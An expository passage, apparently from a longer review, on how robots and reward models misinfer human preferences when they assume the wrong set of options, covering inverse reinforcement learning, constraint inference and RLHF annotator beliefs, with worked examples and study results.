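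Alternatives generated by random noise alone may not be enough to infer what the person wants. Suppose the person's best attempt tilts the cup by 40 degrees, and random slips would have produced tilts of 30 and 50. Because the demonstration is in the middle of this set, a tilt of 40 is equally probable whether the person wants to keep the cup level or spill the coffee. Suppose the robot also considers a simpler alternative, in which the person corrects the tilt less often and the cup leans 70 degrees. If the reward is minus or plus the tilt in tens of degrees, and $\beta = 0.5$, the robot becomes 69 per cent confident that the person wants the cup level.

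The algorithm builds this set from the demonstrations, the controls and the designer's settings, so it can't distinguish a novice who tilts the cup by accident from an expert who tilts it to pour. As Jonnavittula and Losey say, it implicitly treats the demonstrations as the limit of what the person can do. It also assumes the person considered the easier movements, which may not be true.

### Tests with simulated and real people

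Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm in the four simulated tasks described earlier, such as crossing a lava field. The robot chose from a short list of reward functions that the researchers had written. The algorithm generally identified what the simulated person wanted, even though the demonstrations were imperfect.

In the user study, ten students used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. Each of the three tasks made it hard to demonstrate the ideal movement.

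| Task | What made it hard |
|---|---|
| Drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle | The arm had to rotate around the obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the position of its end |
| Stack a marker precisely | The researchers added noise to the arm's movements |
| Carry a cup of coffee upright | Moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup |

The researchers compared their algorithm with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the person could have demonstrated anything, and with a method that used only noisy alternatives. The Bayesian method learned to reproduce the demonstrations, including their faults. The new algorithm estimated the reward weights more accurately than either of the other methods and had lower regret, measured against the best path under the true weights. Participants also rated it higher on all five scales of a survey about matters such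 as whether they would trust the robot.

The study tested only ten students, who may differ from the people with disabilities the method is meant for. All three tasks also prevented people from showing what they wanted, as the algorithm assumes. The study therefore doesn't measure how much worse the algorithm performs when a skilled user can demonstrate the ideal movement.

### Learning from deliberately degraded behaviour

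The method that used only noisy alternatives is a modified version of D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. D-REX trains a program to copy the demonstrator's actions. It then runs this program with increasing amounts of random noise, ranks the less noisy runs above the noisier ones, and fits a reward function to this ranking. Finally, it trains a robot to maximise that reward.

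Suppose the copy plays a driving game and crashes twice without noise, five times with some noise and nine times with a lot. If it passes the same number of trees each time, D-REX learns that crashes are bad and trees don't matter. A robot trained on this reward may avoid crashing altogether, which the demonstrator never managed.

For a less noisy run $\tau$ and a noisier run $\tau'$, D-REX tries to increase

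$$\frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{\exp(R(\tau)) + \exp(R(\tau'))}$$

where $R$ is the total reward of a run. This is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ and the choice set $\{\tau, \tau'\}$. Jonnavittula and Losey accordingly interpret the noisy runs as an assumed choice set, in which the demonstrator could have behaved more erratically and chose not to. D-REX doesn't need to assume that the demonstrator could have done any better.

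Brown and colleagues calculate that about seven random comparisons, each correct under the true reward, are enough to eliminate 99 per cent of the possible reward weights. But comparisons made by adding noise aren't random, and many of them may provide the same information.

D-REX also assumes that adding noise makes behaviour steadily worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this may not hold in more complex domains. It could also fail when a person's controls are restricted. If a joystick forces someone to move an arm across and then down, a little noise might send the arm diagonally across the corner, and D-REX would rank this better path below the original. Kim and colleagues proved that standard methods can keep a fixed error however good the demonstrators become, and their proof also covers ranking methods like D-REX.

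*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) applies the idea of noisy alternatives to more kinds of feedback. The method compares a demonstration with random smooth deformations of it. When a person pushes the robot arm to correct part of its movement, the method compares the corrected part with the robot's original movement and with deformations of the correction. When a person ranks movements the robot has shown them, the method adds no alternatives, because the person has compared only those movements.

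Fifteen people tested Mehta and Losey's method on a real robot arm, five on each of three tasks. Each person gave six pieces of feedback per method. The new method had lower regret than two of the three existing methods on every task, and lower than all three when the task was to keep the arm away from the person. The methods differed in more than their choice sets, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of the noisy alternatives. In separate simulations, methods that used predefined features did as well or better when they had all the relevant features, but the new method matched or beat them when a feature was missing.

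Their method assumes that demonstrations are nearly optimal, which could cause trouble with the tilted cup. It trains a neural network to give the 40-degree tilt a higher reward than tilts of 30 and 50 degrees. A reward proportional to tilt can't produce that ranking, but a neural network can, so the learned reward may be highest at 40 degrees.

### Finding constraints when the reward is known

A robot that already knows the reward can use a person's behaviour to infer which options they had. If someone who wants to get to work quickly never takes the fastest route, the route may be closed to them. Scobee and Sastry (2019) developed this approach, called constraint inference, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

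Their program starts with every option the environment allows and removes those that a possible constraint would forbid. Suppose the removed options have a total probability of $p$ under the current set. If the person demonstrated none of them, removing them makes $N$ demonstrations $(1 - p)^{-N}$ times as probable. Good options that the person never took are therefore the strongest evidence of a constraint.

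Suppose a robot knows that a commuter wants speed, and gives the tram a reward of 1, the train 0 and walking −1. With $\beta = 2$, it expects the commuter to take the tram 87 per cent of the time. If the commuter takes the train five times, removing the tram from the assumed options makes these choices about 24,000 times as probable. Removing walking instead makes them only 1.08 times as probable, because the commuter would rarely have walked anyway.

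Once the tram has been removed from the set of options, removing the walk as well would make the five choices 1.9 times as probable. Since sets containing only the chosen options always fit best, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time and stop when the improvement in fit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes too small. Removing the tram improves the fit by 2.02, and then removing the walk improves it by 0.13. The threshold of 0.1 from their examples would remove both, while a threshold of 0.2 would keep the walk. A single recorded walk would also have prevented the walk from being wrongly removed. In their simulations, false constraints became less common as the number of demonstrations grew.

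They also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking across a floor. They first learned a reward function from walks across the empty floor, then used it to interpret walks with an obstacle in the way. The program located the obstacle, but also marked three empty squares as forbidden. This approach could help in other settings where researchers can observe people before and after a restriction is imposed, as long as what those people want stays the same.

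A single demonstration that breaks a constraint prevents the program from learning that constraint. The program can also miss constraints that make little difference to what people do. In one simulation, it didn't detect a ban on moving diagonally away from the goal, because hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the ban.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on this method. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) addresses constraints that vary continuously. Its method still needs a known reward, such as one for taking the shortest path, and demonstrations that are nearly as good as the constraints allow.

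*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a related method that can infer a restricted robot's physical limits by observing it while it is physically coupled to a demonstrator. In tests with two mobile robot arms, the method's error score fell from 0.190 after one demonstration to 0.009 after eight. The demonstrator's movements also helped reveal the limits, because they were a response to what its partner couldn't do.

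### Why it is hard to infer both together

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

In the Boltzmann formula, removing an option has the same effect as letting its reward fall towards minus infinity, because both take its term in the denominator to zero. A commuter who can't take the tram and one who can't bear trams will therefore make the same choices between tram, train and walking, so the robot can't tell them apart however many trips it observes. This matters when the robot books their travel, because the first commuter might be delighted with a tram ticket, while the second would hate it.

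A robot can get evidence about what people were able to do by observing people with different preferences who face the same constraints. If people who like grass and people who like rocks both avoid a patch of ground, it is more likely that nobody can cross it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea. Its program repeatedly groups people by their apparent preferences, estimates each group's reward weights, and looks for constraints that explain everyone's behaviour.

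They tested it on a grid of 36 squares, with ten routes from a simulated grass-lover and ten from a rock-lover. The program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also wrongly marked some ordinary squares that neither had visited. Both were heading for the same goal, so they had little reason to visit some parts of the grid. The approach also depends on everyone facing the same constraints, so it is poorly suited to assistive robots, whose users differ in what they can do.

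### Rewarding progress instead of modelling the options

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, avoid estimating the choice set. They assume the person reaches the right goal as well as their controls allow, and the robot can make movements the person couldn't. Their method, LfCD-GRIP, rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal, whatever actions it uses.

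The program first trains a neural network to estimate how close each situation is to the goal. A situation $k$ steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value $\delta^k$, where $\delta$ is slightly less than 1. With $\delta = 0.95$, a situation 20 steps from the end gets 0.36, and one 5 steps from the end gets 0.77. The reward for a movement is how much it increases this value.

An earlier version of this approach gave a target value of zero to the situations the robot reached while practising, which discouraged it from looking for shortcuts. LfCD-GRIP fills in some of these values:

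1. The robot practises the task, and the program checks where the network's estimates are reliable. It does this by randomly switching off parts of the network several times and measuring how much the estimate changes.
2. When the robot's path leaves one reliable situation and later reaches another, the program gives the situations in between gradually changing values.
3. The program updates the network, and the robot learns to collect the new rewards. The program then repeats the process.

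Suppose the robot finds a five-step shortcut from a situation 20 steps from the goal to one 5 steps from it. The program counts each step of the shortcut as three steps of progress along the demonstrated route, so it values the situations in between as if they were 17, 14, 11 and 8 steps from the goal. Early in training, the program ignores most of these filled-in values because the network's estimates are still poor. Without this precaution, the robot failed to learn one of the simulated tasks.

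In a simple grid, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically and took 32 steps. The robot could also move diagonally, which allowed a route of 24 steps. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, while the other methods did no better than the demonstrator. In a maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration and averaged 264 steps, while LfCD-GRIP averaged about 100. The version without filled-in values took 113, so most of the improvement came from rewarding progress. A newer method, which learns from added noise as D-REX does, failed to learn a simulated pushing task when the demonstrator's movements were restricted.

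The results depend on some training settings. When Li and colleagues increased the initial training in the grid from two rounds to ten, the average rose to 33.5 steps, which is worse than the demonstrator.

They also tested the method on a real robot arm picking up a cube. People gave 550 demonstrations in a simulator, using a game controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. A robot that copied their actions took about 100 seconds to pick up the real cube, while LfCD-GRIP took 12. The paper calls this ten times faster, though it is closer to eight.

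Li and colleagues acknowledge that LfCD-GRIP needs a task with a clear goal state. The method also can't distinguish a detour the person was forced to take from one they wanted. If someone guides a robot around a rug to keep the rug clean, the method may reward the robot for cutting across it. It also gives the robot no reason to hold a cup of coffee more level than the person did, unless that helps the robot arrive sooner.

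### What each method needs to know

| Method | What the designer must supply | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and simpler alternatives (Jonnavittula and Losey) | The features that matter, how the controls move the robot, and settings for the alternatives | They did about as well as they could, and could have made a simpler or clumsier movement |
| D-REX (Brown and colleagues) | Noise levels and somewhere for the robot to practise | Adding noise to their behaviour makes it worse |
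| Noisy alternatives for several kinds of feedback (Mehta and Losey) | The size and shape of the deformations | Their demonstrations are nearly optimal |
| Constraint inference (Scobee and Sastry) | The reward function, the possible constraints and a stopping threshold | They never break the constraints |
| Joint inference of rewards and constraints (Shah and colleagues) | The features that matter, the number of groups and a stopping threshold | They all face the same constraints |
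| LfCD-GRIP (Li and colleagues) | Demonstrations that end at the goal, and somewhere for the robot to practise | They reach the goal, and any detours are due to their limited controls |

The maker of an assistive arm knows how the joystick moves it but not what each user will want, so it is reasonable to assume that the user's other options were similar to or simpler than what they did. Constraint inference makes more sense when the person's goal is obvious but the obstacles aren't, as with people crossing a room. LfCD-GRIP can ignore the person's options when the task is picking up a cube, because the route hardly matters. But if the direct route passes over someone's laptop, the designer needs to know whether the person went around it by choice.

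## Can a machine notice that its choice set is wrong, and ask?

A robot that doesn't know whether someone avoided a laptop by choice could ask them. But it would first have to suspect that its assumed choice set $C_R$ is wrong. It could suspect this if the person does something outside $C_R$, if no reward function explains their behaviour well, or if their demonstrations vary widely in some respect.

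### A choice that should have been impossible

A choice outside $C_R$ proves that $C_R$ is wrong, so Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot fall back on a safe default.

This alarm only detects omitted options. It misses the error in the peanut example, where the robot wrongly added the dull pack, because the shopper bought the flashy pack, which was already in $C_R$. Even an omitted option goes undetected until the person takes it. Suppose a commuter prefers the train to walking by 1, with $\beta = 2$, and the robot has left out walking. The commuter walks on 12 per cent of trips, so the robot has a 47 per cent chance of discovering its error within five trips and a 72 per cent chance within ten.

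The alarm also conflicts with the advice to assume a large choice set, which is meant to avoid the worst errors. The alarm is the simplest way to detect the errors that remain, but the more options a designer adds to $C_R$, the fewer choices fall outside it and set off the alarm. If $C_R$ contains everything physically possible, the alarm can never go off.

### A person who seems to choose at random

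The second signal is a low rationality parameter, $\beta$. A robot can estimate $\beta$ together with the reward weights $\theta$ instead of fixing it in advance. If the best-fitting $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, the person's behaviour looks nearly random whatever the robot assumes they want.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses estimates of $\beta$ to detect when a robot's reward function lacks a feature the person cares about. The paper fixes the length of the weight vector $\theta$, because doubling $\theta$ and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions. The robot compares 19 sets of weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. It can report a missing feature if the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every set of weights.

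Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | The right weights, with high $\beta$ for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body, which the robot had no feature for | No clear favourite among the weights, with low $\beta$ |
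| The same, from a different starting position | From some demonstrations, that they wanted to avoid the laptop, with high $\beta$ |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Unclear from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The last task was difficult because the ideal path under the robot's formula drops to the table at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually.

For corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from the person's effort:

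$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u_H$ is the person's push, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. Pushing the arm straight down is an efficient way to bring it closer to the table, so it gives a high $\hat{\beta}$. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the arm gives a low $\hat{\beta}$, and the robot largely ignores it.

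In a study with another 12 people, this method had significantly lower regret than a fixed $\beta$ when people corrected a feature the robot lacked, and did about as well when the robot had the feature. The robot didn't learn the missing feature, but it changed the parts of the task it already had right by less.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. The choice set is part of that model, so a low $\beta$ could come from a missing feature or a wrong choice set. Suppose someone seated beside the robot can only push it sideways, and the gentlest push, $u_H^*$, isn't one of their options. The robot will treat their correction as inefficient and may ignore it, even though the robot has the right feature.

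The two errors also need different remedies. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could switch to a richer set of candidate rewards, which makes sense if a feature is missing. But if a joystick forced the person to take a path with a corner, the richer set might include a reward for corners. The fitted $\beta$ would then rise, and the robot would become confident in a preference the person doesn't have.

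### Features that vary between demonstrations

The third signal comes from comparing demonstrations with each other. If someone carries a cup past a laptop at a different distance each time, they may not care about the distance, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this with a separate rationality parameter for each feature:

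$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i \theta_i \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the demonstration $\tau$. Only the product $\beta_i \theta_i$ affects behaviour, so we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person was indifferent to the feature ($\theta_i = 0$) or paid it no attention ($\beta_i = 0$).

Their method, ASQ, works as follows:

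1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with the variation produced by simulated people who either do or don't attend to the feature, and find the most probable set of neglected features. If there are many features, a language model first removes those that look irrelevant to the task.
3. Tell the person which features are unclear, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and request more demonstrations.
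4. Learn the weights of the named features mainly from the new demonstrations, and the other weights mainly from the original ones.

In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more demonstrations. ASQ generally learned a better reward than methods that asked about random features, though the advantage varied between features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also targets underspecified features, but asks people to compare options instead of giving demonstrations. It outperformed a standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten.

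Merker and colleagues then tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot named the unclear feature, the new demonstrations raised the normalised reward by 0.021. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it showed people its current behaviour.

Most of this difference came from step 4. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, naming the feature led to a fall of 0.017. When they applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The researchers didn't test whether the robot could find the neglected feature, because they supplied the right one. They also didn't test whether it could recognise indifference, because they told participants to care about all four features.

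Variation across demonstrations doesn't reliably reveal choice set errors. If a joystick allows only one route past the laptop, every demonstration will pass it at the same distance. ASQ would treat this consistency as evidence that the person was attending to the distance, so it wouldn't ask about it.

### When the wrong reward fits perfectly

In the peanut example, none of the three signals appears. The flashy pack is in $C_R$, the shopper buys it every time, and a preference for flashy packs explains every purchase.

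The next table shows what happens if the shopper only sometimes notices the dull pack. The shopper likes value, and chooses with $\beta = 2$ when they see both packs. The robot assumes the shopper always sees both, and fits $\beta$ to a long record of purchases.

| Trips on which they notice the dull pack | Share of purchases that are flashy | Hypothesis that fits best | Fitted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
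| 100% | 12% | Likes value | 2.0 |
| 80% | 30% | Likes value | 0.9 |
| 57% | 50% | Neither | 0 |
| 20% | 82% | Likes flash | 1.5 |
| 5% | 96% | Likes flash | 3.1 |
| 0% | 100% | Likes flash | The highest value allowed |

A robot that raises an alarm when $\beta$ falls below 1 would do so in the second row, where its conclusion is right, but not in the last three, where its conclusion is wrong. A shopper who almost never sees the dull pack looks more rational than one who always compares the two packs.

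Bobu and colleagues observed a similar failure when people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of their paths from one starting position also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred the wrong aim. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when it considered all 12 demonstrations together. More varied data helped there, but someone who never notices the dull pack will never make a purchase that contradicts "likes flash".

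### Evidence from outside the choices

The robot needs information beyond the purchases to discover this error. A designer who knows how a joystick works can remove paths the joystick can't produce from the choice set before anyone gives a demonstration. That doesn't help when a person doesn't notice an option, but a record of where they looked might.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that the shopper noticed the dull pack. An eye tracker records a glance at the pack 90 per cent of the time if the shopper noticed it, and 20 per cent of the time if they didn't. If it records no glance, the probability that they noticed the pack falls to 11 per cent. After one purchase of the flashy pack, the robot's probability that the shopper likes flash is then 52 per cent, compared with 63 per cent without the eye tracker. Gaze is imperfect evidence, because people can look at something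 without taking it in.

The robot could also move the dull pack to eye level and see whether the shopper's purchases change, much as a website can swap the positions of items.

### Asking about the options

The most direct approach is to ask the person, "Did you see the other pack?" Freedman and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a robot could look for implausible combinations of a choice and a choice set, then ask the person whether the set is right. They left this to future work, and no study appears to have tested asking such a question since.

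Existing methods mostly ask about preferences. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows a person two robot movements and asks which they prefer. It chooses the pair expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward weights. It also generates new environments, for example by moving the objects on a table, to find more revealing comparisons. In a study with 25 people, after six questions per task, the learned reward had a median correlation with the intended reward of 0.97 for a tabletop task and 0.78 for navigation.

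Asking about options is useful in a different way, because the answer can change how the robot interprets everything the person did before. Suppose a robot assumes the shopper sees both packs. After watching them buy the flashy pack five times, it puts the odds that they like flash at about 22,000 to 1. If it asks which pack they prefer and they choose the dull one, the odds fall only to about 3,000 to 1. If it instead asks which packs they had noticed, and they say they had never noticed the dull one, the robot can reinterpret all five purchases using the correct choice set, which returns the odds to 1 to 1.

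However, a robot that is certain of its choice set has no reason to ask, because it expects to learn nothing from the answer. It first has to assign some probability to other choice sets, as in Manski's averaging.

The machine also has to decide which options to ask about, since nobody would answer questions about 1,000 products. The most useful questions are about options like the dull pack, which the person may have missed and would be much more likely to choose under some candidate rewards than others. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) makes two points about preference questions that also apply here. People can't give useful answers about options they can't tell apart, and each question should be worth the time it takes.

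The wording of the question depends on why the option might have been missing. "Did you see the peanuts?" suits the example in which the person may not have noticed them. In Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example, the robot has to work out whether the person is an expert or a beginner, so it should ask, "Could you have held the cup more level?" The question should also refer to the moment of choice, because the person may have discovered the option since then.

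### How a question can change the choice

If the robot asks whether the shopper saw the dull pack, the shopper knows about it from then on and may even put the flashy one back. This could be good for the shopper, but it changes their choice set. The robot should interpret earlier purchases using only the flashy pack and later ones using both. If it applies the new set to the old purchases, it repeats its original mistake.

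Questions can also shift people's attention. When the robot in Merker and colleagues' study named one feature, people's demonstrations varied more on the other features, probably because people paid less attention to those. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) proposes that people also use a robot's questions to guess what it has learned. If a robot asks a shopper about the dull pack, the shopper might conclude that the robot thinks they should buy it.

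A robot can influence the feedback it receives even without asking anything. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm sorting coloured shapes. When the robot was set to succeed in a quarter of its attempts, people failed to correct 11 per cent of its mistakes. When it was set to succeed in three quarters, they missed 3 per cent but made more unnecessary corrections. A robot therefore can't safely assume that someone who doesn't intervene has considered intervening and decided against it.

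An open question asked after the purchase, such as "Which packs did you look at?", avoids drawing attention to a particular option, but people may forget what they saw, as they may have done in the dinner experiments. Researchers could measure both the forgetting and the question's effect on later purchases by hiding the better pack from half of a group of shoppers and questioning only some of each half. They could check the answers against who could have seen the pack, and compare the later purchases of shoppers who were questioned with those of shoppers who weren't.

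## Does showing people the options remove the problem?

A developer who shows people two options on a screen knows their choice set. Language models learn largely from comparisons of this kind.

### Fitting a reward to displayed answers

An annotator reads a prompt (the request to the language model) and two answers, then picks the better answer. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the standard assumption about how annotators choose, the Bradley–Terry model. It is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, a choice set of two, and the scores as rewards. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

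Comparisons reveal only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores changes none of the probabilities.

The developer has a record of both answers, so the reward model never counts an answer that wasn't on the screen as rejected. But the formula still depends on assumptions about how the annotator judged the two answers and why those two were on the screen.

### Judging what the agent will do next

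Annotators often judge something unfinished, such as a few seconds of driving. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people then take into account what they think the agent can do. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training process just described.)

In their main example, one clip shows a car taking a short road along the edge of a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that drives badly may go over the edge, either while copying the clip or after the clip ends.

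Suppose the inland road has reward 0, the cliff road has reward 1 if the car arrives, and falling off has reward −10. With $\beta = 2$, someone who expects perfect driving picks the cliff clip 88 per cent of the time. For someone who expects the car to fall on one trip in five, the cliff road has an expected reward of −1.2, so they pick its clip 8 per cent of the time. The two people want the same things and saw the same clips. A machine that assumes both expected perfect driving will conclude that the second person dislikes arriving early.

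In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the machine has the right choice set but the wrong grounding function. To the person, each clip stands for a longer trajectory, and the machine has no information about how that trajectory ends.

Dandekar and colleagues put this into a formula, the belief-based preference model. Let $\pi_b$ be the policy the person expects the agent to follow. The person gives a clip $\sigma$ the value

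$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t)$$

and picks between two clips by the Boltzmann formula, with $f$ as the reward. Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $A^{\pi_b}$, the advantage, is how much better that action is than the agent's expected behaviour in that situation, if the agent follows $\pi_b$ afterwards. An earlier model by Knox and colleagues has the same form but assumes that people always expect the best possible behaviour.

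An annotator's wrong belief about what the agent can do can cause harm even if the agent learns the preference faithfully. An annotator who overrates a self-driving car will teach it to take a cliff road it can't handle. Dandekar and colleagues therefore define the ideal belief as one that produces the labels that train the agent to perform best. If the labels are unlimited and free of mistakes, and the agent can learn and carry out any policy, the annotator should expect the agent to behave perfectly. Otherwise a more modest expectation may work better.

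They also bound the loss from a wrong belief. Suppose the annotator's estimate of how good one action is in one situation differs from the ideal estimate by $\delta$. Then

$$J_\delta \geq J^* - \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $J^*$ is the expected total reward of an agent trained on the ideal labels and $J_\delta$ is that of an agent trained on this annotator's. With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent loses at most 10. A refined version multiplies the bound by the discounted share of time the trained agent spends in that situation, so a share of 5 per cent lowers the limit to 0.5. The theorem covers comparisons of single actions, annotators who never make mistakes, and an agent that stores a separate action for every situation and obeys every label. The proof also relies on the ideal belief being accurate about the value of each action.

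To test less idealized conditions, Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent on a 49-square grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated annotator could be wrong about how often. The table gives the average total reward after training on preferences between 100 random trajectories.

| Rate the annotator assumed | Agent's true rate: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
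|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception is the agent whose true rate of random moves was 0.1, which did best when the annotator assumed it made none. The reward also doesn't fall steadily as the belief gets further from the truth. In this grid, underrating a perfect agent lowered the reward by at least 4.4, while assuming the clumsiest agent was perfect lowered it by only 1.1, so the table is weak support for a general rule that annotators should expect less of agents.

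The human study tested whether beliefs affect real preferences. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and would be riskier if the car drove imperfectly. For example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched no video.

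Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 per group. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers about 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

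A crash video might make people think about danger on the road in general without changing their beliefs about this car. The researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn. A language model rated the crash group's replies as less favourable, which suggests that their beliefs about the car did change. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and the researchers didn't train a car on the results.

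Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators typical examples of the agent's current behaviour before they judge it. They warn that a developer could steer the labels by hiding the agent's failures.

The same issue may arise when people judge a language model's partial reasoning. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people imagine how the reasoning will continue and compare it with what the model could have done instead. For instance, an annotator may prefer an untidy first half of a proof to a neat one because they can see that the neat one leads nowhere. If this is right, annotators compare the displayed answers partly with alternatives that aren't displayed. The argument draws on psychological research about how people evaluate decisions in general.

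### Differences that people miss

Annotators may also fail to notice what makes one complete answer better than another. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary from one comparison to the next. The log odds that the annotator picks the first answer are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta \, \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after considering everything relevant, $\beta$ is how much of this difference affects their choice, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a tendency to pick the longer answer.

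A nearly even split between two answers can therefore mean that they are close in value or that the difference is hard to notice. Suppose there is no default. If two answers differ in value by 0.2 and $\beta = 1$, 55 per cent of annotators pick the better one. If one answer contains a dangerous but inconspicuous error, so that the difference is 4 and $\beta = 0.05$, 55 per cent again pick the better one. A standard reward model will give the two answers in each pair nearly equal scores.

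More labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, because they reveal only the product $\beta\Delta$. Inattention also makes it harder to learn which answer is better. By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better answer with a 5 per cent error rate takes at least 82 labels when $\beta\Delta = 0.2$. Halving the attention raises the minimum to 325.

When attention differs between pairs, a reward model can rank answers wrongly even though most people judge each pair correctly. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is easy to see, but A's differences from B and from C are hard to see. The next table uses one of Xing's cases, in which each pair appears equally often. The last column comes from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices.

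| Comparison | True difference | Annotators who pick the better answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B first. The Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by how often they win overall when every pair appears equally often. B wins 64 per cent of its comparisons because its advantage over C is obvious, while A wins 60 per cent. A language model trained on these scores would learn to give answer B.

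No set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. The log odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2.0 for B over C, so consistent scores would give 2.4 for A over C, but the annotators' choices give 0.4. Xing looked for such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Without ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models.

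Mismatches around such loops accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds. In simulations where every model had a single true score, chance alone produced 2.5 per cent on average, and results as large as the real one were rare ($p = 0.008$). The data therefore seem to contain something that a single score per model can't represent, though its effect on predictions is small. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the evidence ($p = 0.06$).

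This doesn't show that inattention is the cause. Xing points out that the votes combine many people and many prompts. If programmers favour one model and poets another, their combined votes can form loops even if everyone notices everything.

Developers could look for hidden differences by recording how long people take to choose. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, they took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time therefore indicated the size of the difference, which a single choice did not. But the experiment had no large differences that were hard to see, so it doesn't show whether timing would distinguish a close pair of answers from a pair with a hidden error. An annotator who misses the error might answer quickly and confidently.

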